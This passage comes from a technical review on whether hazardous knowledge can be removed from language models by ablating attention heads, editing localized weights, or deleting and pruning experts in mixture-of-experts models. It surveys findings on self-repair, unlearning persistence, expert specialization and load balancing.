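For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the right answer's logit, with the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers run on the changed input. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer can spread to later ones. In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that adds 10 to the right answer's logit lowers that logit by only about 3.

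The repair happens partly because a later attention layer contributes more, and partly because late feed-forward networks, which normally push the leading answer down, push it down less when it is weaker. This happens within a single run of the model, without retraining. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause here, though some researchers had attributed such backups to it.

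*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related adjustment in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama-3.1-8B, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from the mean.

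When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's reversal of it changed roughly in proportion. Removing part of a layer's output therefore also removes some of the reversal that would have followed, so the measured loss is smaller than the removed part's own contribution.

Both studies examined whole layers, so neither gives a figure for single heads. They leave open whether the WMDP result on the 8B model was weak because the knowledge does not depend on particular heads or because it depends on heads that have backups. Researchers trying to understand the model can treat such compensation as a source of error to correct for, but it directly undermines a developer's attempt to restrict the model, because the model can still answer the question after the head is removed.

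### Whether finding a skill tells you where to remove it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a developer should find where a model stores something and make the change there. The tests used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

They located each fact by causal tracing. In one example the prompt says that the Space Needle is in the city of, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the undamaged values from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and sees how much of the probability returns:

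$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

An effect near 1 means that those layers carry nearly all the information needed for the answer. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. They applied it at different layers and compared its success at each layer with the tracing effect there.

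Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, which ROME's developers had chosen to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But the result also held for edits that erased facts instead of replacing them. Across all the kinds of edit and editing methods tested, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what layer choice explained.

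In their interpretation, tracing finds where information passes through the model, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the output, and a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the outcome depends on the kind of localization. They call causal tracing and similar methods "output tracing", because these rank parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. They argue that such methods tend to select the parts that extract a fact and put it into the required form, and that the better target is the feed-forward layers that first look the fact up. To find these layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal state, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply.

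Guo and colleagues then retrained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They changed only the chosen parts and kept the number of adjustable weights equal between the main methods. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than the other edits did. To test whether the edits persisted, they followed Deeb and Roger, retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Models edited by output tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

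The 20% figure is encouraging but comes from one narrow task. For example, when the team changed the sport of every basketball player, the retest wasn't very informative, because a model that relearns half of the players can guess the rest. On a broader set of facts, the model showed no recovery after any method's edits, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

This distinction helps explain the head results. Bair and colleagues' search ranks heads only by their effect on a score, so it is a form of output tracing. On math, it found heads that pass numbers to the neurons that do the calculation. On WMDP, it found heads that seem to turn an answer into a letter. In both cases, removing the heads disables a step before or after the model uses its knowledge. Guo and colleagues' experiment gives reason to expect that such a removal is easy to reverse.

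Researchers still dispute whether it matters which regions of a model are changed to remove knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions picked out by localization. This could mean that location does not matter, or that the localization methods picked the wrong regions. Nobody could tell which, because nobody knew where the knowledge was.

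In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed the uncertainty about where a model stores knowledge by choosing the location themselves. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. During further training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all. They then tried to erase the details of three groups with unlearning methods while keeping those of the other three.

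To measure whether a method had found the right weights, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target set showed a stronger sign of editing than one from outside it. Chance gives 0.5. On email addresses in the 1B model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached 0.515, although the model's answers showed almost as much forgetting as with any method they tried. An "oracle" that was given the right weights reached 0.915 with a much simpler unlearning rule.

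Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered models on personal data from other people and prompted them up to 200 times for each erased person. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on numerical details, and the 7B model altered with a method called MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

These results reconcile much of the disagreement. A method can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights that hold it, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Changing the right weights seems to make the removal last longer, as Guo and colleagues argued. But the experimenters had confined the knowledge to known weights in advance, which gave the oracle an advantage that no developer has with an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in a normal model may not be localized at all, and suggest confining sensitive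 data to chosen parameters or modules during training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) adds that the model matters as well as the method. With the data and unlearning algorithm held fixed, models with more separate representations gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining for all three algorithms tested.

### Removals that raise a score

Deleting a head can also make a model better at something. When Bair and colleagues removed L0H14 from the 3B model, it produced 40% more swear words, and removing L0H16 led to 20% more. The test has only 12 prompts, and the model may have become more willing to answer them without becoming more able. Still, a developer who removed either head to suppress hazardous knowledge would have increased another unwanted behaviour.

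Nguyen and colleagues searched for such gains deliberately. They zeroed each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and compared all 175 combinations of one to three of those ten. On new questions, removing the chosen heads raised the score in all 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks. Nine of the gains were below 3 points, and the smallest on the coding test was 8 exercises out of 500, which could easily be chance. The largest gains are harder to attribute to chance, such as SmolLM3's 13 points in arithmetic and Llama-3.2-3B's 6.3 points on the same test.

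The equations of their toy model show how a conflict between two tasks can produce such a gain. Three inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each randomly 1 or −1. Task A supplies $U$ and $V$ and wants the answer $bV$, so $U$ is a distraction. Task B supplies $U$ and $W$ and wants $aU + cW$. The model can give each input only one weight, whatever the task, and its average squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2.$$

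Training sets $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$, which suit both tasks, and sets $w_0 = a/2$ as a compromise between them. If $a = 2$, the error on each task is 1. Removing the head that carries $U$ sets $w_0$ to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

The errors depend only on the total weight, which the three heads could share in any proportion. One head ends up with nearly all of it because each head's contribution is a product of several trained numbers. While these numbers are small, each grows at a rate that depends on the size of the others, so a head with a slight lead grows faster and supplies the whole weight before the other heads have grown. Chance determines which head does this separately for each input, so the head that carries $U$ has a 2/3 chance of not carrying $V$ and a 2/3 chance of not carrying $W$. The probability of a clean removal is therefore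 4/9. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism produced the gains in the real models.

If something similar does happen in real models, its effect depends on which skills conflict. Removing task B would also improve task A, which is useful if task A is arithmetic but creates a new hazard if it is another restricted subject. The usual check for collateral loss can miss this because it measures drops in the average score on harmless benchmarks, and a gain on one benchmark can also hide a loss on another. After removing heads to suppress one subject, a developer should therefore retest the other hazardous subjects separately, checking for gains as well as losses. Refusal can also depend on a small set of components, so the developer should also retest requests that the original model refused.

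## What the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialize in

If language models store facts mainly in their feed-forward networks, mixture-of-experts models look promising for restricting what a model knows, because a developer can delete whole experts. Deleting experts helps only if knowledge of the restricted subject is concentrated in a few of them, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training divides subjects this way.

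The disagreement goes back to technical reports on open models from 2024. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 of them for each token, and its developers found that routing followed particular tokens and syntax more than subject. OpenMoE's developers found no coherent pattern when they compared topics, languages and tasks, according to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025). They did find experts for special characters and auxiliary verbs. By contrast, *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) counts the report on OLMoE, a fully open model with 64 experts per layer and 8 active, among those that describe experts as specialists in broad domains.

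Mixtral may have too few experts to divide subjects finely, as Olson's team suggests for models with 8 to 32 experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, instead suspect that the cause is its training, which probably started all the experts as copies of one existing network. Neither group tested its explanation.

### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

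Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialization comes from the model's internal representation of text and that the routing design has little to do with it. Because the router only multiplies a token's vector $x$ by the matrix $W_r$, the scores of two tokens $i$ and $j$ differ by

$$r(x_i) - r(x_j) = W_r(x_i - x_j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|r(x_i) - r(x_j)\| \le \|W_r\|\,\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

Here $\|W_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If that factor is 2 and two tokens' vectors are 0.1 apart, each expert's score differs by at most 0.2 between the two tokens. In the earlier example, four experts scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two ran. Changing each score by at most 0.2 can't raise the third expert's score above the second's, so the same two experts run for both tokens.

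This bound is loose, because token vectors vary mostly along a few main directions and the router may respond weakly to the others. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps only the main directions. Splitting the difference into the part that $\Pi$ keeps and the part it discards gives

$$\|r(x_i) - r(x_j)\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| + \|W_r(I-\Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|.$$

The last term is small when the data vary little outside the main directions. The important quantities are then the distance between two tokens along those directions and how strongly the router responds to those directions.

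The team checked this on the middle layer of five models, comparing all pairs of tokens within 16 passages of web text. Tokens with similar vectors always had similar router scores. Tokens with different vectors sometimes did too, as expected, since the router reduces a long vector to a few dozen numbers. The paper's summary calls similarity of vectors "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the inequality and the data support only "sufficient". Even then, tokens with similar vectors can use different experts when two experts' scores are nearly tied, because a tiny difference can decide which one runs.

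The same pattern held for whole passages. The team compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 of mathematics and found that passages with similar average vectors activated similar experts. Two passages from the same collection had more similar vectors than two from different collections. This explains the domain differences in reports like OLMoE's without requiring a mechanism that recognizes domains. It also explains why a word's context matters. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer, but increasingly different ones in later layers.

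At a finer scale, expert use becomes hard to interpret. The team ran solutions by 60 models to 30 competition problems through three MoE models. Solutions by different models to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to different problems did. So a model's way of writing seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. Because all 30 problems were mathematics, the experiment doesn't show that mathematics and law would share experts to the same degree.

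### How load balancing works against specialization

Developers don't leave routing entirely to the representation, because they usually penalize uneven use of the experts. The penalty commonly has the form

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. The effect on specialization depends on which tokens the shares cover. Take a layer with two experts, one active per token, and a router that sends Thai to one and Hindi to the other with near certainty. If the developer computes the penalty over one Thai passage, the shares are 1 and 0 and the penalty is 2. Splitting the Thai tokens evenly would lower it to 1, so training pushes the router to mix the languages. If the developer computes the penalty over a Thai and a Hindi passage together, each expert already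 has half the tokens, the penalty is already 1, and there is no such pressure.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models with one MoE layer of 32 experts, 4 active per token, on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. They scored each expert's specialization as the largest share of its tokens that came from a single language, then averaged the scores over the experts. An expert whose tokens are 90% Thai scores 0.9, while one whose tokens are split evenly among the eight languages scores 0.125. They counted only tokens that clearly belong to one language, because digits and punctuation appear in all eight.

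Across 98 configurations, the number of passages over which expert use was balanced mattered far more than the balancing method. With one passage at a time, specialization increased only when some experts were left underused. Balancing over up to 64 passages allowed both much more specialization and much more even use of experts. Many public training frameworks balance over whatever tokens are on one device, which in large training runs is often a single passage. Developers who use the default may therefore suppress specialization unintentionally. Balancing over a single passage would also directly counteract a method like EMO, which keeps each document within a shared pool of experts.

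The team also built a reference router that reserves four experts for each language. It reached a lower loss than every learned router they tried, but only when about half of the tokens, the ones least tied to a language, could go to any expert. Restricting every token to its language's experts gave the worst result. Clean separation can therefore help a model, provided that general material is exempt from it.

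Falke's team then trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 passages gave a lower loss than balancing over 4 and used the experts just as evenly, with the largest gains on specialized text such as mathematics. They infer that the experts specialized more, but ordinary data has no known correct routing to check this against. Languages with separate scripts are also much easier to tell apart than virology is from the rest of biology.

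Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain the same pressure mathematically. Suppose that each token's vector is $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what is specific to that token. They prove, for a simplified balancing penalty and small router scores, that near-perfect balance requires $W_r\mu$ to be almost the same number for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax nor the choice of the top experts, so $\mu$ has almost no effect on routing. If a small batch contains only virology, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the text as virology. The tokens in the next batch share something else, and the router has trouble learning the directions that separate subjects.

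In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, token vectors grow more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction they share. Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty, showed no such suppression. But the two models also differ in their training algorithm, and Trinity-Mini's token vectors don't grow more alike with depth, so the comparison is only suggestive.

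### A few experts that serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a few experts in each layer receive much of the router's weight whatever the subject. They sorted MMLU's subjects into nine areas and averaged the weight that the router gives each expert in each area. They use the name "Standing Committee" for the experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of the areas and best combine high rank with steady rank. The committees they list for OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have two to five members per layer and receive between 30% and 70.5% of the total weight. In the layer with the highest share, a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee is four of the 64 routed experts. That model also has two shared experts, which its designers added so that the others could specialize.

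By default, however, the team recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. MMLU prompts usually end with the same few characters whatever the subject, typically "Answer:". If theirs did too, the committee may consist largely of experts that are active when the model is about to answer. This would explain why routing looked so concentrated in models trained to spread tokens evenly. The team also analyzed web text, which has no such fixed ending, but their main figures come from MMLU. The committee also depends on the number of active experts. When the team reduced this number from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

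The claim that other experts handle subject knowledge rests on a small case study of which tokens activate which experts. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" consistently activated committee members across several areas. Chemical symbols and biomedical terms were usually spread over many experts, depending on context. Deleting one expert might therefore not remove a model's knowledge of chemistry, since knowledge outside the committee isn't necessarily concentrated anywhere.

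### What single experts respond to

Other researchers find more order because they examine meaning or individual experts. Olson and colleagues tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning when its spelling stays the same. They gave six models, including DeepSeek-R1 with 256 routed experts per layer, pairs of sentences in which a word such as "carry" had either the same sense or two different ones. In every model, the two uses shared more experts when the sense was the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers, but even there it was at most several hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts. The result fits the geometric argument, since a word used in the same sense should have similar vectors.

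Herbst and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or types of code, from the activity of a few neurons. In 12 models, single neurons inside experts signalled a concept more reliably than single neurons in dense models, which have one undivided feed-forward network per layer. The advantage grew as models ran a smaller fraction of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the team tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it and picked the best expert for each concept.

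The researchers had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text on which each one contributed most. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish an expert's text from other experts' text, mostly with an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE continues chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closes LaTeX brackets, and a third works mostly on patents and legal documents. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than specializing in whole subjects or simply processing tokens.

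To check the descriptions, they wrote sentences that should trigger a given OLMoE expert and measured how much it directly raised the probability score of the expected next word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, this shows little more than that the router chose the expert, though that is still some evidence for the description, because a random expert would run for only one token in eight. They also compared the words each expert promotes with its layer's average, after sorting the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups. Experts looked most specialized with 5,000 groups, which the team take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But this measure of difference tends to rise when the same words are divided into smaller groups, so part of the result comes from the grouping itself.

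Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoided choosing categories in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a layer's output using a few active features out of about a million learned ones. A feature's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's output, and the layer's output is itself a weighted sum over experts, so each expert's share can be calculated exactly:

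$$a = w \cdot y + b = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big(w \cdot E_i(x)\big) + b.$$

Here $w$ and $b$ belong to the feature, and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $i$. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest router weight averages 23% of the total, but the expert that contributes most to a feature supplies 51% of the positive contributions. So router weight understates how unequally the active experts contribute. In the three layers the team examined, one or two experts dominate 85% to 93% of features. Layer 30 has one expert for Java and Android, another for front-end web code and another for geography and weather. The experts fall into eleven broad domains, and those that share many features mostly cover related topics.

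Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and kept the top 6.25% for each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. So the models have neurons that specialize by domain, but these neurons are spread over experts that serve several domains. The router tends to send a domain's tokens to experts that hold an unusually large share of that domain's neurons, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. A study that counts tokens can therefore be right to find a domain preference even if another is right to find no clean boundaries.

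The neurons also differ with the format of the text. For the same subject or language, those for multiple-choice questions and those for free-form text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% within either format. A search for virology experts that uses only WMDP questions could therefore find experts for answering multiple-choice questions, much as the search for WMDP heads did in the smaller Llama models.

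### What happens when experts are weakened

None of these measurements shows what a model loses without an expert. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, changed the experts' influence, though mainly upward. They estimated which tokens of a question matter most to the model and called these domain-specific, then scored each expert $e$ for a domain $D$ by

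$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big].$$

An expert scores high if it is often active in the domain and mostly handles the important tokens. In ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, the team tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert and tested each model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model improved, by 3 to 45%, and the team concludes that all ten contain domain-specific experts.

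The largest gains may have another cause. Boosting about 1% of the experts raised gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score from 50.2 to 79.2, but fine-tuning raised it to 79.8, and boosting experts involved in general reasoning raised it to 78.0. Three such different changes produced similar scores, so the original model was probably losing points for a reason unrelated to chemistry, such as failing to finish its answers. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which started from a normal score, gained only 1.5 points on average over four subjects.

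Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished experts used in a domain from experts that affect the output. They identified "domain experts" by how often and how decisively the router selects them, and "driver experts" by perturbing the router's scores and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted. The two groups overlap but are not the same. The table compares the results of weakening experts, including those of Wang, Xu and colleagues, who blocked the committee in one layer at a time.

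| Study | Experts weakened | Model and test | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Committee in an early, middle or late layer, blocked | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU | 39% → 12%, 9% or 3% |
| Do and colleagues | 20 biology experts, turned down to a tenth | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro biology | 76.4% → 77.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Domain experts, scores cut by a fifth | Mixtral, naming emotions | 51.4% → 43.1% |
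| Hu and colleagues | Driver experts, scores cut by a fifth | Mixtral, naming emotions | 51.4% → 44.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Domain experts, scores cut by a fifth | DeepSeek-MoE, naming emotions | 60.8% → 55.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Driver experts, scores cut by a fifth | DeepSeek-MoE, naming emotions | 60.8% → 51.5% |

The biology result matters most for restriction. Turning the same 20 experts down to a tenth did not lower the biology score, although boosting them fivefold raised it to 78.7. An expert can therefore improve answers on a subject when boosted, even if the model doesn't depend on it for that subject. Deleting those experts to suppress biology would probably leave the model answering about as well as before.

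Blocking the committee, by contrast, stopped the model from working normally, as losing the universal head did to the Llama model. The share of questions it didn't answer rose from 3% to 36–38%, and after the late-layer test only about 5% of its remaining answers were right, far worse than guessing. The team acknowledge that they didn't block random experts for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much more the committee matters than other experts.

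Hu's team say that weakening driver experts does more damage, which is true for DeepSeek-MoE but not for Mixtral. The drops show that these experts matter for naming emotions, but a developer would also need to know how much unrelated skills declined.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether usage predicts importance. They ranked the experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by four common statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average weight. At each of 200 positions in Wikipedia text, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, then compared the damage to the next-word prediction. If the statistics predicted importance, removing the highest-ranked expert would reliably do more damage. None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a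 reliable difference.

Redundancy is a large part of the reason. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that were tested, removing seven of the eight active experts from one layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a drop of at most about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431, which corresponds to a drop of about 35%. The last layer was also the only one tested where the router's weight for the specific token predicted which expert mattered, and it did so only weakly.

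These results don't rule out experts that are important for particular subjects, because the team used general text and each expert's overall usage and didn't compare subjects. They also removed experts at only one position and in one layer at a time. A single expert does occasionally matter. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with a specially designed router in which removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9% after a phrase about a patient's diagnosis. This example covers only one word in one sentence, and the ordinary models above have different routers.

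### Choosing experts to delete

A developer who ranks experts by how often virology text uses them may put general-purpose experts at the top, and deleting those would damage the model's performance on every subject. Ranking experts by how much more virology uses them than other subjects do makes more sense, but the choice would still be crude. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhou and colleagues find that about 16% of the experts, or roughly 21 of the 128 in each layer, hold a disproportionate share of a typical domain's neurons. Those experts contain 83% of the neurons that are important to that domain alone. Deleting all of them would leave the other 17% in place and also remove neurons that serve other domains. Across the six models, only 28 to 40% of a domain's top neurons are exclusive to it.

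The geometric argument implies that the collateral loss would fall on harmless biology, which is close to virology in the model's representation, so the router will tend to send both to the same experts. The fine division of labour that Zhuo and colleagues describe helps only a little, because with about a million features and 128 experts, the average expert in layer 30 dominates roughly 9,000 features. A restricted topic might account for a small fraction of them.

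The results of the search also depend on the text used. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing them by their use in a single paragraph. The loss on questions from four unrelated topics rose by less than 10%, so the other 20 experts seemed dispensable. When the text also included the model's answers, the loss rose substantially. A developer who records routing only while the model reads questions could therefore miss experts it needs to write the answers.

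Finally, an expert can be active in texts on a subject without storing the knowledge a developer wants to remove. The OLMoE expert for chemical suffixes probably runs in most chemistry texts, but it helps the model finish the names of compounds. Deleting it might make the model misspell "glutamine" without removing its knowledge of how to make a toxin. Herbst and colleagues advise treating their descriptions of experts as tentative and checking them by ablation.

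## Keeping or deleting whole experts, in ordinary models and in one trained for it

Engineers already delete experts from mixture-of-experts models to save memory, a technique known as expert pruning. Each token uses only a few experts, but the next token may need different ones, so a server has to keep all of them loaded. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, note that experts account for 116 of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B. Deleting half the experts would shrink the model from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

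Engineers who prune a model want to preserve all its abilities, whereas a developer restricting a model wants to remove a particular one. Still, pruning experiments are the best available evidence on what a model can and can't do after losing whole experts.

### Scoring experts and deleting the lowest

In most pruning methods, the engineer runs the model on sample text, called the calibration set, and records what each expert does. The engineer then scores each expert in a layer and deletes the lowest-scoring ones, together with their rows in the router. The simplest score is the number of tokens routed to the expert.

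Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that also takes account of what the expert contributes:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\, \|E_j(x)\|.$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of tokens for which expert $j$ runs, $g_j(x)$ is the weight the router gives it, and $\|E_j(x)\|$ is the length of the vector it outputs. The score is the average size of the expert's contribution when it runs. Suppose one expert runs for 1,000 tokens and contributes 0.2 each time, while another runs for 10 tokens and contributes 2 each time. Pruning by token count would delete the second expert. REAP deletes the first, because it keeps experts that contribute a lot when they run, even if they run rarely.

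The size of the contribution matters because the router replaces a deleted expert with the next in line, $i$, at some new weight $g'_i(x)$. Ignoring a small rescaling of the other experts, the layer's output changes by

$$\|g_j(x)E_j(x) - g'_i(x)E_i(x)\| \le g_j(x)\big(\|E_j(x)\| + \|E_i(x)\|\big).$$

The engineer doesn't know in advance which expert the router will promote for each token, so REAP minimizes the part of this bound that can be measured beforehand.

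Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts in every layer of two very large models without retraining the models. They chose which experts to delete using REAP scores calculated on code and other task-specific text. The average coding score fell from 63.6 to 61.9 in Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 63.1 to 62.4 in Kimi-K2. When they deleted the least-used half instead, the scores fell to 1.0 and 5.6. Deleting experts by REAP score caused larger drops outside coding in Kimi-K2, whose average on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0 to 64.3 and whose score on tool use over several turns fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

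The sample text matters as much as the formula. When general web text replaced code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some models to zero. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, found the same in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. Their method, EASY-EP, adds up the same weighted output sizes over the tokens of one subject, and gives more weight to tokens whose vectors the experts change most. When they used 25 worked examples per subject to choose the best 128 experts, the model averaged 66.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for the whole model. When they used web text instead, math and coding scores both fell to zero.

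The examples used to choose experts also had to include the model's answers. Using coding questions alone gave a coding score of 50.9, and adding the answers raised it to 61.1. This supports the earlier warning against recording routing only while the model reads the question.

### What redundancy means for a restriction

Most experts seem almost unnecessary in the most extreme pruning results. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) kept only 32 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-235B and adjusted the weights of those 32. The model scored 94.7 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.6 before pruning.

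In the same experiments, however, deleting a *random* quarter of the experts in each layer reduced the coding score to zero, both in this model and in the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. Which experts are deleted can therefore matter more than how many, since a model can keep a skill after losing three quarters of its experts if those are chosen well.

Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts and saw little effect, but they did so in only one layer and at one position. Deleting a random quarter of the experts removes, on average, two of the eight that each token would have used, in all 94 layers of the larger model, so the errors can build up. GLM-4.5-Air, which also has a shared expert that the team left in place, did better in the same test, keeping 22.4 of its 65.3 points. The shared expert may explain that, though the models differ in other ways too.

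The successful deletions are discouraging for a developer who wants to remove a skill. If a model can do mathematics with 32 experts per layer, it doesn't need the other 96 for mathematics, although many of them surely run on mathematical text in the intact model. A developer who deletes a few experts because they are often active on a subject could easily choose ones the model doesn't need for that subject.

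A subject may not depend on one particular set of experts. Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-V3 to 128 experts per layer in two ways, once with EASY-EP and once using only the router's weights. In their comparison, the two methods select substantially different experts. Over eight benchmarks, the model averaged 54.1 when pruned with EASY-EP and 53.8 when pruned with the router's weights, compared with 54.1 for the whole model. If two different halves of a model each support the same abilities, deleting the experts that belong to only one of them may not remove those abilities.

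Three lines of research from late 2026 examine where this redundancy comes from, and they don't all point to the same conclusion for restriction.

Tseng and colleagues start from the observation that experts work in groups, so the damage from deleting several may be more than the sum of the separate damages. Their method, HOPE, squares the total contribution of the deleted experts. If two experts that serve the same token contribute $a$ and $b$, the squared loss is $a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, and a method that scores experts one at a time ignores the last term. HOPE records these products in a matrix $F$ and chooses which experts to delete by solving

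$$\min_p\; p^\top F p, \qquad F_{ij} = \text{average of } g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|\,\|E_j(x)\|,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ goes and 0 if it stays, and the total number of deletions is fixed. In GLM-4.5-Air, the entries for pairs are on average 33% as large as those for single experts.

That figure is only weak evidence of cooperation, because each entry is a product of positive numbers. Any two experts that run together get a positive entry, even if their outputs are unrelated or cancel out. Performance after deletion is better evidence. When Tseng and colleagues deleted 40% or 50% of the experts, HOPE beat REAP in every test of software engineering by agents, by 2.8 points on average. The advantage was smaller for simple factual recall, which is closer to what a developer would want to remove. Still, HOPE's results mean that experiments on single experts, such as those in the previous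 section, may underestimate the effect of deleting a well-chosen group.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measured how much experts overlap. They took the average output vector of each expert in a layer and asked how many independent directions these vectors occupy. If $p_j$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th main direction, one of their measures is

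$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big).$$

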